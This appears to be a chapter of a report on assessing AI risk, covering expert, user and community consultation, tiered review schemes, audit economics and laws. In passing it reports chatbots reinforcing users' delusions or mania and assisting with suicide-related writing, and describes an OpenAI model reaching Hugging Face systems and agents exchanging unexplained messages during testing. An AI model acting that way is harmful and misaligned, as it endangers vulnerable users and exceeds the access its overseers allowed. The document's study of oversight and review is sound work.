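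### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

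The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the health system used that to measure how ill the patient was. But the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and his care costs $6,000. If extra help goes to everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, only the first patient gets it, although the second arguably needs it more.

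Exposing this problem required someone to question the choice of cost as the target, and a doctor or social worker who knew why people miss appointments would have been well placed to do so. Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would not have exposed it, because both predictions in the example could be correct to the dollar.

Doctors were already using the scores, so consulting them would not necessarily have worked. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a low score could reflect poor access to treatment, that data scientists may not have seen how far unequal access would distort a measure based on cost, and that compliance staff may not have known how to test for the disparity. Each group may have had part of the answer. A doctor who sees only a finished score has little reason to ask how the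 developers defined illness, so developers should consult doctors before they define it.

Patients would have had even more trouble finding the fault, since people who never hear about an extra programme can't complain about being left out. Researchers needed rich data on a working algorithm to find it. Their study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They later built a fairer and more accurate version, which suggests that the health system could have fixed the problem without losing accuracy.

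### Domain experts: a laboratory trial with beginners

AI companies worry that their models could help an untrained person do dangerous biological work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used experts' knowledge to design a test and had beginners take it, instead of asking biologists how likely such help is.

1. **Choosing what to test.** The researchers consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. They settled on five laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus, but used unrelated, low-risk materials.
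2. **Recruiting and paying participants.** They recruited 153 adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus for completing the study.
3. **Dividing them at random.** All participants received four hours of training in using AI. Then 76 of them got access to the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 got the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.
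4. **Letting them work.** Over eight weeks, participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received a goal for each task, but no instructions and no help from staff.
5. **Scoring the results.** The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.
6. **Deciding what to publish.** The advisory board considered whether the results could help someone do harm, and authorised publication.

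Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It also tested models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A company could cite the trial as evidence that those models gave beginners modest help at most, but not as evidence about its latest model or about people with laboratory training.

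The experts' predictions were less useful than their help with the design. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that AI would more than double participants' success rate, from 12% to 27%. They overestimated the beginners. The researchers, however, underestimated beginners' ability to grow cells. They expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the group without AI succeeded. People who have done a procedure for many years may have forgotten which parts are hard.

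The trial was not fully independent of the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund it, as did Sentinel Bio, and each had a representative on the advisory board. Funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers had registered their main comparison in advance, which made it hard to change it after seeing the results. Still, the advisory board authorised publication, so it would have been better to keep funders off it.

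The trial's 153 participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 23,000 hours in total. Few risks justify that much time, but a smaller version of the method would suit many systems. For example, the debt adviser could write ten difficult loan applications, and the lender could watch how new loan officers handled them with and without the model's score.

### What to do when experts disagree

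For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They had similar training and used the same scoring guide, but they agreed poorly. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

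Interviews showed that the psychiatrists' disagreements reflected different priorities, not simply carelessness. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Suppose a reply immediately gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might give it 5 out of 5, while one who worries that the person will disengage might give it 1. The average of 3 would represent neither psychiatrist's judgment.

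Three psychiatrists are a very small sample, but Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting and found them almost evenly split too.

This gives whoever picks the experts a lot of power. A company could get a favourable verdict on a cautious chatbot by inviting only cautious psychiatrists, even if all of them were honest and well qualified. An outside assessor should therefore choose the experts and include people from different schools of thought. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement instead of averaging it away. In a risk assessment, this could mean printing each expert's score with a sentence of explanation, and sending the chatbot replies they disagree about most to someone who must make a decision and defend it.

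### Users: incident reports

An incident report is a user's account of a case in which a system caused harm or nearly did. The lender could collect these reports from its loan officers, who use the system.

1. It puts a "report a problem" button next to every score, and also accepts reports by phone. Anyone who uses the model can report, during paid working time.
2. The form asks what the officer was trying to do, what the model did and what happened next. The software attaches the application and the version of the model.
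3. A reviewer outside the development team removes personal details, ranks the report by severity and tries to reproduce the fault on the same version.
4. If the fault is real, the reviewer adds it to the risk assessment, gives a named person the job of fixing it, and turns the case into a permanent test for later versions.
5. The reviewer tells the officer what happened. People who never hear back soon stop reporting.

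Officers also need protection, particularly if reporting a fault means admitting their own mistake. Aviation has a good precedent. NASA collects safety reports from US pilots and removes their names before the aviation regulator sees them.

Reports can reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common those faults are. If one in fifty officers who encounter a fault reports it, ten reports mean about 500 cases. If the lender then makes the reporting button bigger, reports might double even though the model hasn't changed. To measure how often something goes wrong, the lender needs to have someone examine a random sample of cases.

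Clinicians did this kind of review for Ash, an AI app for mental health support. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), they found 80 high-risk conversations that the app's automatic safety classifier had not flagged. Ash had given an appropriate crisis response in 77, leaving 3 failures in 800 conversations (0.38%). A developer who looked only at the classifier would have counted 80 failures. The lower figure better describes what users experienced, but it depends on clinicians' judgement of what was appropriate, and Jafari's psychiatrists would probably have disagreed about some of those replies.

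### Affected communities: a citizens' panel

People who are refused a loan never see the lending model's interface, so they can't give feedback through it. Before using the model widely, the lender could hold a citizens' panel, which brings ordinary people together for several days to learn about an issue, question witnesses and make recommendations.

1. An organisation outside the lender writes to a random selection of recent applicants. From those who accept, it draws 24 people, half of them refused, with extra places for people with irregular incomes.
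2. The lender pays the organisation in advance. The organisation pays each member a day rate, plus travel, childcare and interpreting if needed, whatever they end up recommending.
3. On the first weekend, the panel learns in plain language what the model predicts, which data it uses and how often it is wrong for different groups. The lender's staff and a critic of the model both present their case, and members can ask for other witnesses.
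4. On the second weekend, members study real decisions with the names removed, compare them with their own experience and list the harms they see.
5. They write recommendations in their own words and record any disagreement.
6. The statistician adds each harm to the risk assessment and tests it where she can. If members believe that the model mistakes seasonal workers for defaulters every winter, she can calculate the error rate for those workers month by month.

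The lender still chooses the topic and supplies most of the facts, whereas in a community-led audit the affected people choose the question and collect the evidence. In 2020, workers for the US delivery company Shipt pooled their pay records, with help from a researcher at MIT, to find out how a new pay algorithm was affecting them. They found that a large minority were earning less. They didn't need the company's permission, but they could see only what they were paid, not how the algorithm calculated it.

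A panel is better for a system that nobody has used yet, because there are no decisions for a community to audit. Once the system is running, an audit is harder for a company to steer than a panel. The lender could get some of the benefits of both by giving the panel a small budget to commission its own tests.

### Has consultation changed any AI systems?

On 31 August 2026, Transluce published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people in a mental health crisis. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the 14 behaviours it measured. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory. Transluce then used automated judges to score over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions from eight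 developers.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. But recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

The experts clearly shaped the evaluation, but it is unclear whether the evaluation changed any models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to it in Axios' *Study* (2026). OpenAI welcomed the signs of progress and said it had more work under way, Anthropic called such reports important, and Google said Gemini continued to improve. None of them named a change it had made or would make because of the findings. The improvement in newer models came before the report, so the report can't have caused it. Developers' own consultations with clinicians may have helped, but so may lawsuits over suicides and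 better training in general.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a test of AI replies in realistic conversations, which it had developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, according to its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Such a test may give experts more influence over products than a critical report would, because developers can train and compare models with it in mind. The drawback is that OpenAI, whose own models are evaluated with the test, also chose which experts to invite and what to do with their advice.

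Transluce had good reason to simulate people in crisis, since a chatbot might harm real ones. But simulated users may not behave like real ones. Clinicians gave the simulated users in a different safety test mixed ratings for realism (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). To make its own simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had extracted from real chats.

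The people who wrote those chats helped improve the evaluation, but presumably few of them knew it. *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI, holds that people participate only if they know they are participating. By that standard, these users supplied data but were not consulted. People who have recovered from a crisis could safely review a list of behaviours to measure, and they might notice things clinicians overlook, such as which well-meant phrases made them close the app.

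### Token and extractive consultation

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which organisations use the language of participation to make a project look fairer than it is. In city planning, for example, some cities require public workshops before they grant a permit, but organisers can run the workshops for show and ignore what people say. MEASURE 1.3 could have the same effect on AI companies, since a company that needs proof of consultation can hold a meeting in the week before launch and use the attendance sheet as that proof.

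Participation can also be extractive, meaning that a company benefits from people's time and knowledge but gives them little in return. Sloane and colleagues point out that billions of web users help to produce and improve AI systems, often without consent or pay, for example by labelling pictures to prove they are human. This problem is older than modern AI. According to *Power to the People?*, large US companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office technology more cheaply, without having to benefit the workers who took part.

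Sloane and colleagues recommend asking for consent, letting people opt out and paying contributors. Short consultations should fit their setting, and organisations that claim to pursue justice should build long-term partnerships and share what they know.

Paying panel members would fix only part of the problem. Suppose the seasonal labourer earns $200 for a day on the panel and explains how his money runs out each winter, and the lender then uses this to reject seasonal workers more efficiently. He was paid fairly, but his evidence was used to harm people like him. Agreeing in advance on what the lender may do with members' evidence would protect him better than a higher fee. For instance, the lender could promise to use the evidence to find and correct errors but not to add new reasons for refusal.

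Even Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can easily meet the standard of a long partnership, but that difficulty doesn't justify doing nothing. If an afternoon with six loan applicants exposes a serious fault in a lender's model and the lender fixes it, the consultation was worthwhile, even if the lender never speaks to them again. It becomes participation-washing if the lender tells the public that "the community" approved the model.

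### Who speaks for a community, or for nearly everyone?

The easiest way to consult a community is to invite the head of an organisation that represents it. The head knows many members' stories and isn't easily intimidated by a room of engineers. But she may be unelected, her organisation may hope for a donation from the company, and her priorities may differ from those of the people she speaks for. Randomly chosen members are more typical of the community but easier to talk over. A panel could include both, as long as it records their views separately.

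Members of an affected community also disagree with each other. Some people the lender refused want it to approve more loans, while others who once borrowed too much want it to approve fewer. Summarizing all loan applicants' opinions as a single view is as misleading as averaging the psychiatrists' scores.

A 2020 article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, proposes a rotating panel of stakeholders from different fields to investigate the effects of algorithmic decisions. They suggest attaching it to a new international regulator. Such a panel would not depend on invitations from companies. Rotation can also stop members from growing too close to a company, though new members would have to learn the subject each time.

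These problems get much worse with a general-purpose model. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and its answers also affect their families, pupils, patients and colleagues. Any panel will leave many of these people unrepresented. If a group makes up 1% of the public, a random panel of 50 has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of its members. A panel of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but the average is only three, and they might not mention what makes them different.

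Starting from a specific harm is more practical than trying to consult the whole public. A developer worried about mania could consult 30 people with bipolar disorder and their families, and one worried about cheating could consult teachers and pupils. Transluce similarly focused its evaluation on suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. This approach only covers harms that somebody has already thought of. Incident reports that anyone can file, including people who don't use the model, would help catch others.

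Sloane and colleagues also warn that consultation loses value as a product spreads beyond the place where people were consulted. Advice from patients in Boston may be wrong for patients in Lagos. Organisations that deploy a model can partly address this by consulting the people it will affect locally. A hospital can talk to its own patients much more easily than OpenAI can. But the hospital can't retrain the model, so the developer has to accept reports from hospitals and answer them.

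Public consultation can still have a traceable effect on a general-purpose model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this work to its training rules. One principle is a small result, and people outside the United States had no vote. But outsiders can trace it from the public's suggestions to a product, which they can't do for the clinicians' advice on mental health.

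### Publishing what people said and what the company did

A company can best answer the charge of tokenism by publishing each recommendation next to its response. For the lender, part of this record might look like this:

| What the panel said | What the lender did | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model mistakes seasonal workers for defaulters every winter | Changed its definition of a bad loan and retrained the model | The statistician confirmed a higher error rate from December to March |
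| Refusal letters don't explain what to do next | Will rewrite the letters by June | Loan officers had reported the same problem |
| People should be able to have a person decide instead | Refused, except on appeal | The lender says it would need 40 more staff |

Such a record helps readers judge whether the consultation was token. It probably was if the lender accepted only suggestions about the wording of letters and refused everything that would cost it money. Good reasons for refusing are also worth publishing, because they give the panel and outside critics something specific to dispute, such as how the lender arrived at 40 staff.

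The record should also include how the organisers chose and paid participants, what they showed them and who funded the exercise. Transluce did much of this for its own work by publishing the transcripts, a template of its agreements with the companies and the conditions it had worked under. The companies could in turn publish a list of the findings they accept and the date by which they expect to fix each one.

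Some of what people say has to stay private. A panel member may describe a debt she has hidden from her family, and a user may report a fault that criminals could exploit. The organisers can publish the type of harm without the personal details, and withhold details of a fault until the company has fixed it. They should let members check the summary before publication, because a company that writes it alone can recast reports of serious harm as suggestions for improving the customer experience.

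## How should risk tolerance decide who reviews a system, and when?

MEASURE 1.3 lets an organisation's risk tolerance decide how much consultation it needs, and the organisation must also decide who reviews each system and how thoroughly. Two weekends with a paid citizens' panel may be worthwhile for a loan model, but few companies would hold one for software that summarises their own meetings. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources, and advises organisations to put the most effort into the systems with the highest risk. But NIST provides no scale for this, and a manager can't tell from a policy of "low tolerance for discrimination" whether to ask a colleague or hire a laboratory.

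### How existing schemes sort systems by risk

Several published schemes link the risk of a system to the review it gets. Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before they automate a decision about a member of the public. They then use the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* to find out how many experts they need. OMB, the White House budget office, gave US agencies a simpler test in April 2025. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts an international safety standard to mining machines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what leading AI developers do.

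| Scheme | What sets the level | Lightest review | Strictest review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian departments | Points from 65 questions about risk | None | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| US agencies | Whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | None | A colleague who took no part in development |
| US mining machines | How badly a failure could injure someone | One independent person | A separate department and a third party |
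| Frontier AI developers | How close a model is to a dangerous capability | A check of the developer's own tests | Outside tests that use the assessor's own methods |

Canada's scheme is the most detailed, but adding up points can hide a serious harm. The questions about data are worth up to 55 of the 169 points, and those about the system's impact on people are worth up to 52. A system with the maximum for impact and for the type of decision (another 8 points), but no other points, would score 60, or 36%. That would put it at Level II of four, "moderate impact". A real system that dangerous would probably score points elsewhere too, but low-risk data shouldn't be able to offset a severe harm.

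Safeguards can also lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation takes 15% off the system's risk score. A system with 130 points (77%, Level IV) then has 110.5 (65%, Level III) and needs one expert reviewer instead of two. It may also need less senior approval. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, the head of the department could approve a Level III system, but only the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, could approve one at Level IV.

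The reviewer's first job under the Canadian scheme is to check the level the department gave itself, which is the scheme's best feature. If the answers look wrong, the reviewer should stop until the department has resolved the problem. But Level I systems have no peer reviewer, so nobody makes this check when a department wrongly rates a system Level I. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage a backlog of benefit claims show a score of 30, well within Level I. The score may be right, but the scheme didn't require an expert to confirm it. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one, so knowing less about a system can reduce the review it gets.

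The US test is quicker, but all high-impact systems must meet the same minimum requirements, and the reviewer always works for the agency. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign the assessment, which at least makes one person responsible. Small pilots are exempt.

Sammarco and Fries base the level of independence directly on the possible injury, so no other factor can offset it. They also suggest more independence when a design is new or complex, or has no service history. However, they count a separately managed division of the same company as a third party, so even their strictest review may not involve anyone outside the company.

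Under the developers' approach, how much outside testing a model gets usually depends on the developers' own tests of how close it is to a dangerous capability. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, it gets a light review when it most needs a thorough one.

### Four ratings and a rule

An organisation can combine the better parts of these schemes. Before anyone announces a launch date, an employee outside the development team rates the system on four factors, using facts the developers supply.

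| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Wasted time or a small cost | A lost job, loan or home, or a treatable injury | Death, or damage too large for anyone to compensate |
| Reversibility | Someone can undo the harm in days | Undoing it takes months or an appeal | Nobody can undo it |
| People affected | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Uncertainty | Long record in the same use | Good tests but little real use | New kind of system, or no good tests |

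The severity rating sets the minimum level of review. The level goes up by one if at least two of the other factors are high, and no factor lowers it. An unknown answer counts as high, which is the opposite of the Canadian rule. An organization's risk tolerance determines the cut-offs for these ratings. A hospital might treat 100 patients as a large number, for example, but it should decide that before it rates any system.

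| Level | Who reviews | Depth | Who is consulted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | An internal non-developer expert | A day or two with the system and its settings | A few users |
| Full | An outside assessor, plus an internal expert who follows up | Several weeks, with data, documents and interviews | Domain experts, users and affected people |
| Deep | Assessors from two outside organisations, plus internal reviewers who can stop the release | Months, with logs and training records (at least assurance level AAL-2) | The same groups, plus outsiders whom an accident could reach |

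The cut-offs and the following three cases are invented, and an organisation should adjust them to its own work.

#### An internal meeting summariser

A company gives its 400 employees a tool that writes summaries of internal meetings. All four ratings are low, so the tool gets a light review from someone in information security who did not set it up. She checks who can open the summaries and compares 30 of them with recordings. If she finds no serious mistakes, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of summaries contain one. That is good enough here because people who attended a meeting can correct its summary.

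She asks a few employees what the tool gets wrong, including someone with a strong accent and someone who often misses meetings and relies on the summaries. The company turns the tool off for personnel meetings because a leaked summary of a meeting about redundancies would do more damage than a misheard date, and nobody could undo the leak.

The review should reopen if the vendor replaces the underlying model, a summary leaks, or staff start using the tool with customers. It should also reopen if managers want to use summaries as evidence in disciplinary cases. Someone could then lose their job because of an error, which would raise the severity to medium and require an outside assessor, even if the software hadn't changed.

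#### A hiring screen

A retailer buys software that scores 40,000 job applicants a year, and its recruiters consider only the top fifth. In the US government, AI used as the basis for decisions about access to employment counts as high-impact (ML Strategies, 2025). The retailer rates severity and reversibility as medium, because a rejected applicant can apply again but has lost that job. It rates the number of people affected as high and uncertainty as medium, so the system gets a full review. If the vendor won't explain how it tested the software, uncertainty rises to high and the system needs a deep review, so the retailer has good reason to find another vendor.

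The retailer hires an outside assessor with no ties to the vendor, and a statistician from outside the recruitment department follows up the findings. Epic's sepsis model performed differently from one hospital to another, so the assessor tests the screen on the retailer's own applicants. Recruiters who can't see the scores read a random sample of 500 rejected applications. If they would have interviewed 50 of those people, the screen is probably turning away about 3,200 suitable applicants a year, or 10% of the 32,000 it rejects. The assessor also checks whether the screen wrongly rejects some groups more often than others, which may need a larger sample.

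An occupational psychologist advises on whether the scores measure anything relevant to the job. Recruiters explain when they ignore the scores, and the retailer pays some rejected applicants, including people with disabilities or career gaps, to describe what the application form left out.

The retailer should reopen the review if it changes the cut-off score, installs a new version, or uses the screen for a different kind of job. It should also reopen the review after an upheld complaint or a sudden change in who passes. A change in who passes matters because applicants can change even when the software doesn't. If most of them start writing their applications with AI, for instance, a score that used to reflect care and clear writing may no longer mean much.

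#### A frontier model used inside its developer

A developer has trained its most capable model yet and wants its engineers to use it for months before release. All four ratings are high. The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to begin the review before the engineers start using it.

The developer can start by giving the model to twenty employees, with no internet connection and every task monitored. Before the model gets more users or permissions, internal reviewers with the power to stop the project examine what happened, as do assessors from two outside organisations, one of them embedded with the developer. The two organisations should have no close ties to each other, and both should run their own tests of how close the model is to dangerous capabilities instead of accepting the developer's estimate. This staged approach slows the developer down, but its engineers can do some useful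 work during the review.

The developer consults specialists in biological and cyber risks, and the employees who will work with the model every day. It should also consult companies whose systems the model could reach by accident. Hugging Face was an affected community in OpenAI's tests, although it had not agreed to take part. A developer can't brief every company on the internet about a secret model, but it could consult a few large platforms in confidence and give everyone else an emergency contact.

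The review should reopen if further training makes the model much more capable, the company gives it new tools, or monitoring covers a smaller share of its work. Unexplained behaviour should also reopen it, even if nobody can yet say what harm it might cause. At OpenAI, a rule like this would have made someone responsible for finding out why agents were exchanging messages.

### When outside review is worth the cost

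A company with many systems at the middle level may not be able to afford an outside assessor for all of them. A simple test can help it choose. Outside review pays when

p × Δd × L > cost of the review,

where p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, Δd is how much the review adds to the chance of catching it, and L is the loss that catching it would avoid.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.05, Δd is 0.4 and L is $4 million. The review is then worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $4 million = $80,000, so it would be worth buying at $50,000. But suppose only $500,000 of the loss would fall on the company, through refunds and legal fees, while customers or applicants bore the rest. The review is then worth only 0.05 × 0.4 × $500,000 = $10,000 to the company, which would refuse to pay $50,000 for it even though society would have a net gain of $30,000.

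Economists call the part of the loss that falls on others an externality. In this example, the company would pay for the review voluntarily only if it expected to bear at least $2.5 million of the $4 million loss. Liability could raise its share to that amount, or a customer could make the review a condition of buying the system. A company that wants to behave well can count the whole $4 million when deciding whether to pay for the review.

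The result depends heavily on Δd, which companies can easily overestimate. A value of 0.4 is possible only if the existing reviews miss at least 40% of serious faults. If they miss 20% and the outside assessor would catch half of those faults, Δd is 0.1 and the review is worth only $20,000, even to society. An assessor with poor access, or one the company chose for being lenient, might add almost nothing. The formula also assumes that the company fixes whatever the assessor finds. The cost of the review should include any delay, which can also harm people if the system is better than what they use now.

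#### Where the formula fails

For catastrophic risks, the formula's result depends mostly on a guess about p, the probability of the disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a review raises the chance of preventing it by 10 percentage points. The review is worth $100,000 if p is one in a million, and $100 million if p is one in a thousand. Nobody can currently measure p well enough to choose between these figures, so a developer can justify almost any decision by picking a convenient number. The developer's own losses are an even worse guide, because a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, which is 1% of the damage.

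Some harms also can't sensibly be measured in money. An employer should not skip a check for racial discrimination because the rejected applicants would have earned only slightly less elsewhere. An average also treats a small, certain loss as equal to a tiny chance of an unrecoverable disaster, even though the disaster would leave no opportunity to learn from the mistake.

NIST accepts that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where organisations can't settle how to set a risk tolerance. In those cases, it's better to base the decision about review on the severity rating. The deep review then goes ahead without an estimate of p, and the formula is useful at most for choosing between two assessors or two sets of tests.

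### When to review, and how findings expire

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants don't wait for the finished product. The The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains that their standard, IEC 61511, specifies five stages for assessment. The first covers the analysis of hazards and the safety requirements, the second the design, and the third the installed system. The last two cover the system in operation and after modification. For AI, five occasions are similarly useful:

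1. **Before training or internal use.** Reviewers can still change the purpose, the data and the permissions cheaply. Canadian departments complete their questionnaire at the start of design and again just before the system goes live, since what they built may differ from what they planned.
2. **Before release.** The assessor should test the version that people will actually get. The Government of Canada suggests allowing one to three months for a peer review, starting early enough for the department to fix what the reviewer finds.
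3. **After major changes.** A new model, new data, a new group of users or a new permission can each introduce faults.
4. **After incidents.** The reviewers should find out what went wrong and also why the last review didn't catch it. Near misses count.
5. **At fixed intervals.** These reviews catch gradual changes that nobody noticed. Sammarco and Fries strongly recommend both yearly and half-yearly follow-ups for machines whose failure could kill someone, by reviewers as independent as the original ones.

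A developer can easily avoid the third occasion for review by splitting one large change into ten small ones and calling each of them minor. The company should therefore compare every update with the last reviewed version rather than last week's.

A finding goes out of date when it no longer describes the system people are using. This can happen because developers changed the model, the users or their data changed, or attackers invented a method that the original assessor couldn't have tried. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that some reviews describe a single point in time and may miss later changes. For example, METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, nearly four months before the review came out.

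Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an unnoticed change makes a finding wrong. The chance that the finding still holds is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, after six months and about 54% after a year. A company that wants to be at least 90% sure would have to check again after two months. For a meeting summariser, a yearly check is probably enough because a mistake does little harm. For a frontier model that changes every few weeks, scheduled checks can only back up the other triggers.

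A change to a system or its use may invalidate only some of an assessment's findings. Sammarco and Fries allow companies to reuse an earlier assessment if they also assess the effect of whatever has changed since. If the retailer starts using its hiring screen for managers as well as shop staff, the findings about data security may still hold, but the error rates may differ. To allow reuse, each finding should state the version, date and use it applies to, and which changes would invalidate it. Canadian peer reviewers already record the date and model version. Without these details, a finding is hard to withdraw, and a company may keep quoting it for years.

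### Can organisations excuse themselves from review?

An organisation that sets its own risk tolerance can set it high enough to avoid review. Several advocacy groups made a broader version of this argument to NTIA, predicting that self-regulation would fail to prevent harm from AI.

US agencies provide some evidence for the objection. They had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's safeguards to high-impact uses of AI or stop using them. When the news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress, some had met the requirements, others had reclassified uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying isn't necessarily evasion, since an agency may have been too cautious at first. If an agency decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, OMB also requires it to publish a summary of the decision and the reasons for it. But reclassifying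 is clearly easier than completing the review, and agencies make that decision themselves even though they benefit from it.

A system can also escape review because the organisation never lists it, whether deliberately or through disorganisation. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that the Small Business Administration had published its first inventory of AI uses only that March, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials couldn't say why earlier inventories hadn't appeared, and cited missing records and staff turnover.

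The usual objection to uniform rules is that they would waste the time of the few qualified assessors on harmless software. Suppose a company rates five of its 100 systems as dangerous and can get 100 days of an assessor's time each year. Under a uniform rule, the hiring screen and the meeting summariser get one day each, and the assessor learns little about either. If the company concentrates on the dangerous systems, each can get 18 days, with 10 left over.

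This is a good reason to vary the depth of review, but not to let the company make the final decision about which systems are dangerous. The assessor could use the remaining 10 days to check the ratings of 10 systems chosen at random from the other 95. If the company had underrated 10 of those 95, the assessor would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. The checks would take up a tenth of the budget and give the company a reason to rate all its systems honestly.

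Langevin (2026) argues in *Who Governs Government AI* that agencies need freedom to judge the risks of their own work, because a tool for doctors can cause different harms from one for police, but that they don't need different procedures for judging those risks. Under the current US rules, agencies decide how often and how deeply to reassess a system, and Langevin worries that the thoroughness of reviews will depend more on an agency's staff and budget than on its risks. When she compared agencies' plans, she found that a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its procedure, although its work can affect people's liberty.

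A fixed list of systems that need review would remove the easiest excuses for skipping it. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* include one list of systems that always need an impact assessment, another of systems that don't, and a screening procedure. An organisation could adopt such lists voluntarily, or a law could impose them. It would also help to make companies explain themselves publicly. The accounting firm PwC proposed to NTIA that companies should have to disclose outside assurance or explain that they had none. PwC sells assurance and would profit from this rule, but companies would be embarrassed to publish a weak excuse.

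The objection is strongest where the organisation doesn't bear the risk. A retailer may reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk on a hiring screen, but it can't accept a risk on behalf of 40,000 applicants who had no say. Calling that decision "risk tolerance" hides that the applicants bear most of the risk. The organisation's tolerance should therefore govern reviews of systems like the meeting summariser, where the harm stays mostly inside the company. Somebody else should set the minimum level of review for systems where outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

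## What do laws and codes require, and do mandatory audits work?

A law can set a minimum level of review that a company can't lower by declaring a high tolerance for risk. By December 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York State and New York City had passed rules that mention outside assessors of AI systems, but few of these rules require a company to hire one.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
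| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Passed, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | Outside assessment of some products and biometric systems, self-assessment of most others |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | In use, but signing is voluntary | Outside assessment, with two exceptions |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest online platforms | In force | Yearly outside audit |
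| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Licensed private verifiers | Proposal | Neither, but a reward for companies that volunteer |
| White House Accord | Signed, without legal force | Outside assessment, as a promise |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Proposal | Outside assessment |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force since July 2023 | Yearly outside audit |

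### The EU AI Act lets most providers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, requires a conformity assessment before a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) puts a high-risk system on the market. The assessment checks whether the system meets rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers.

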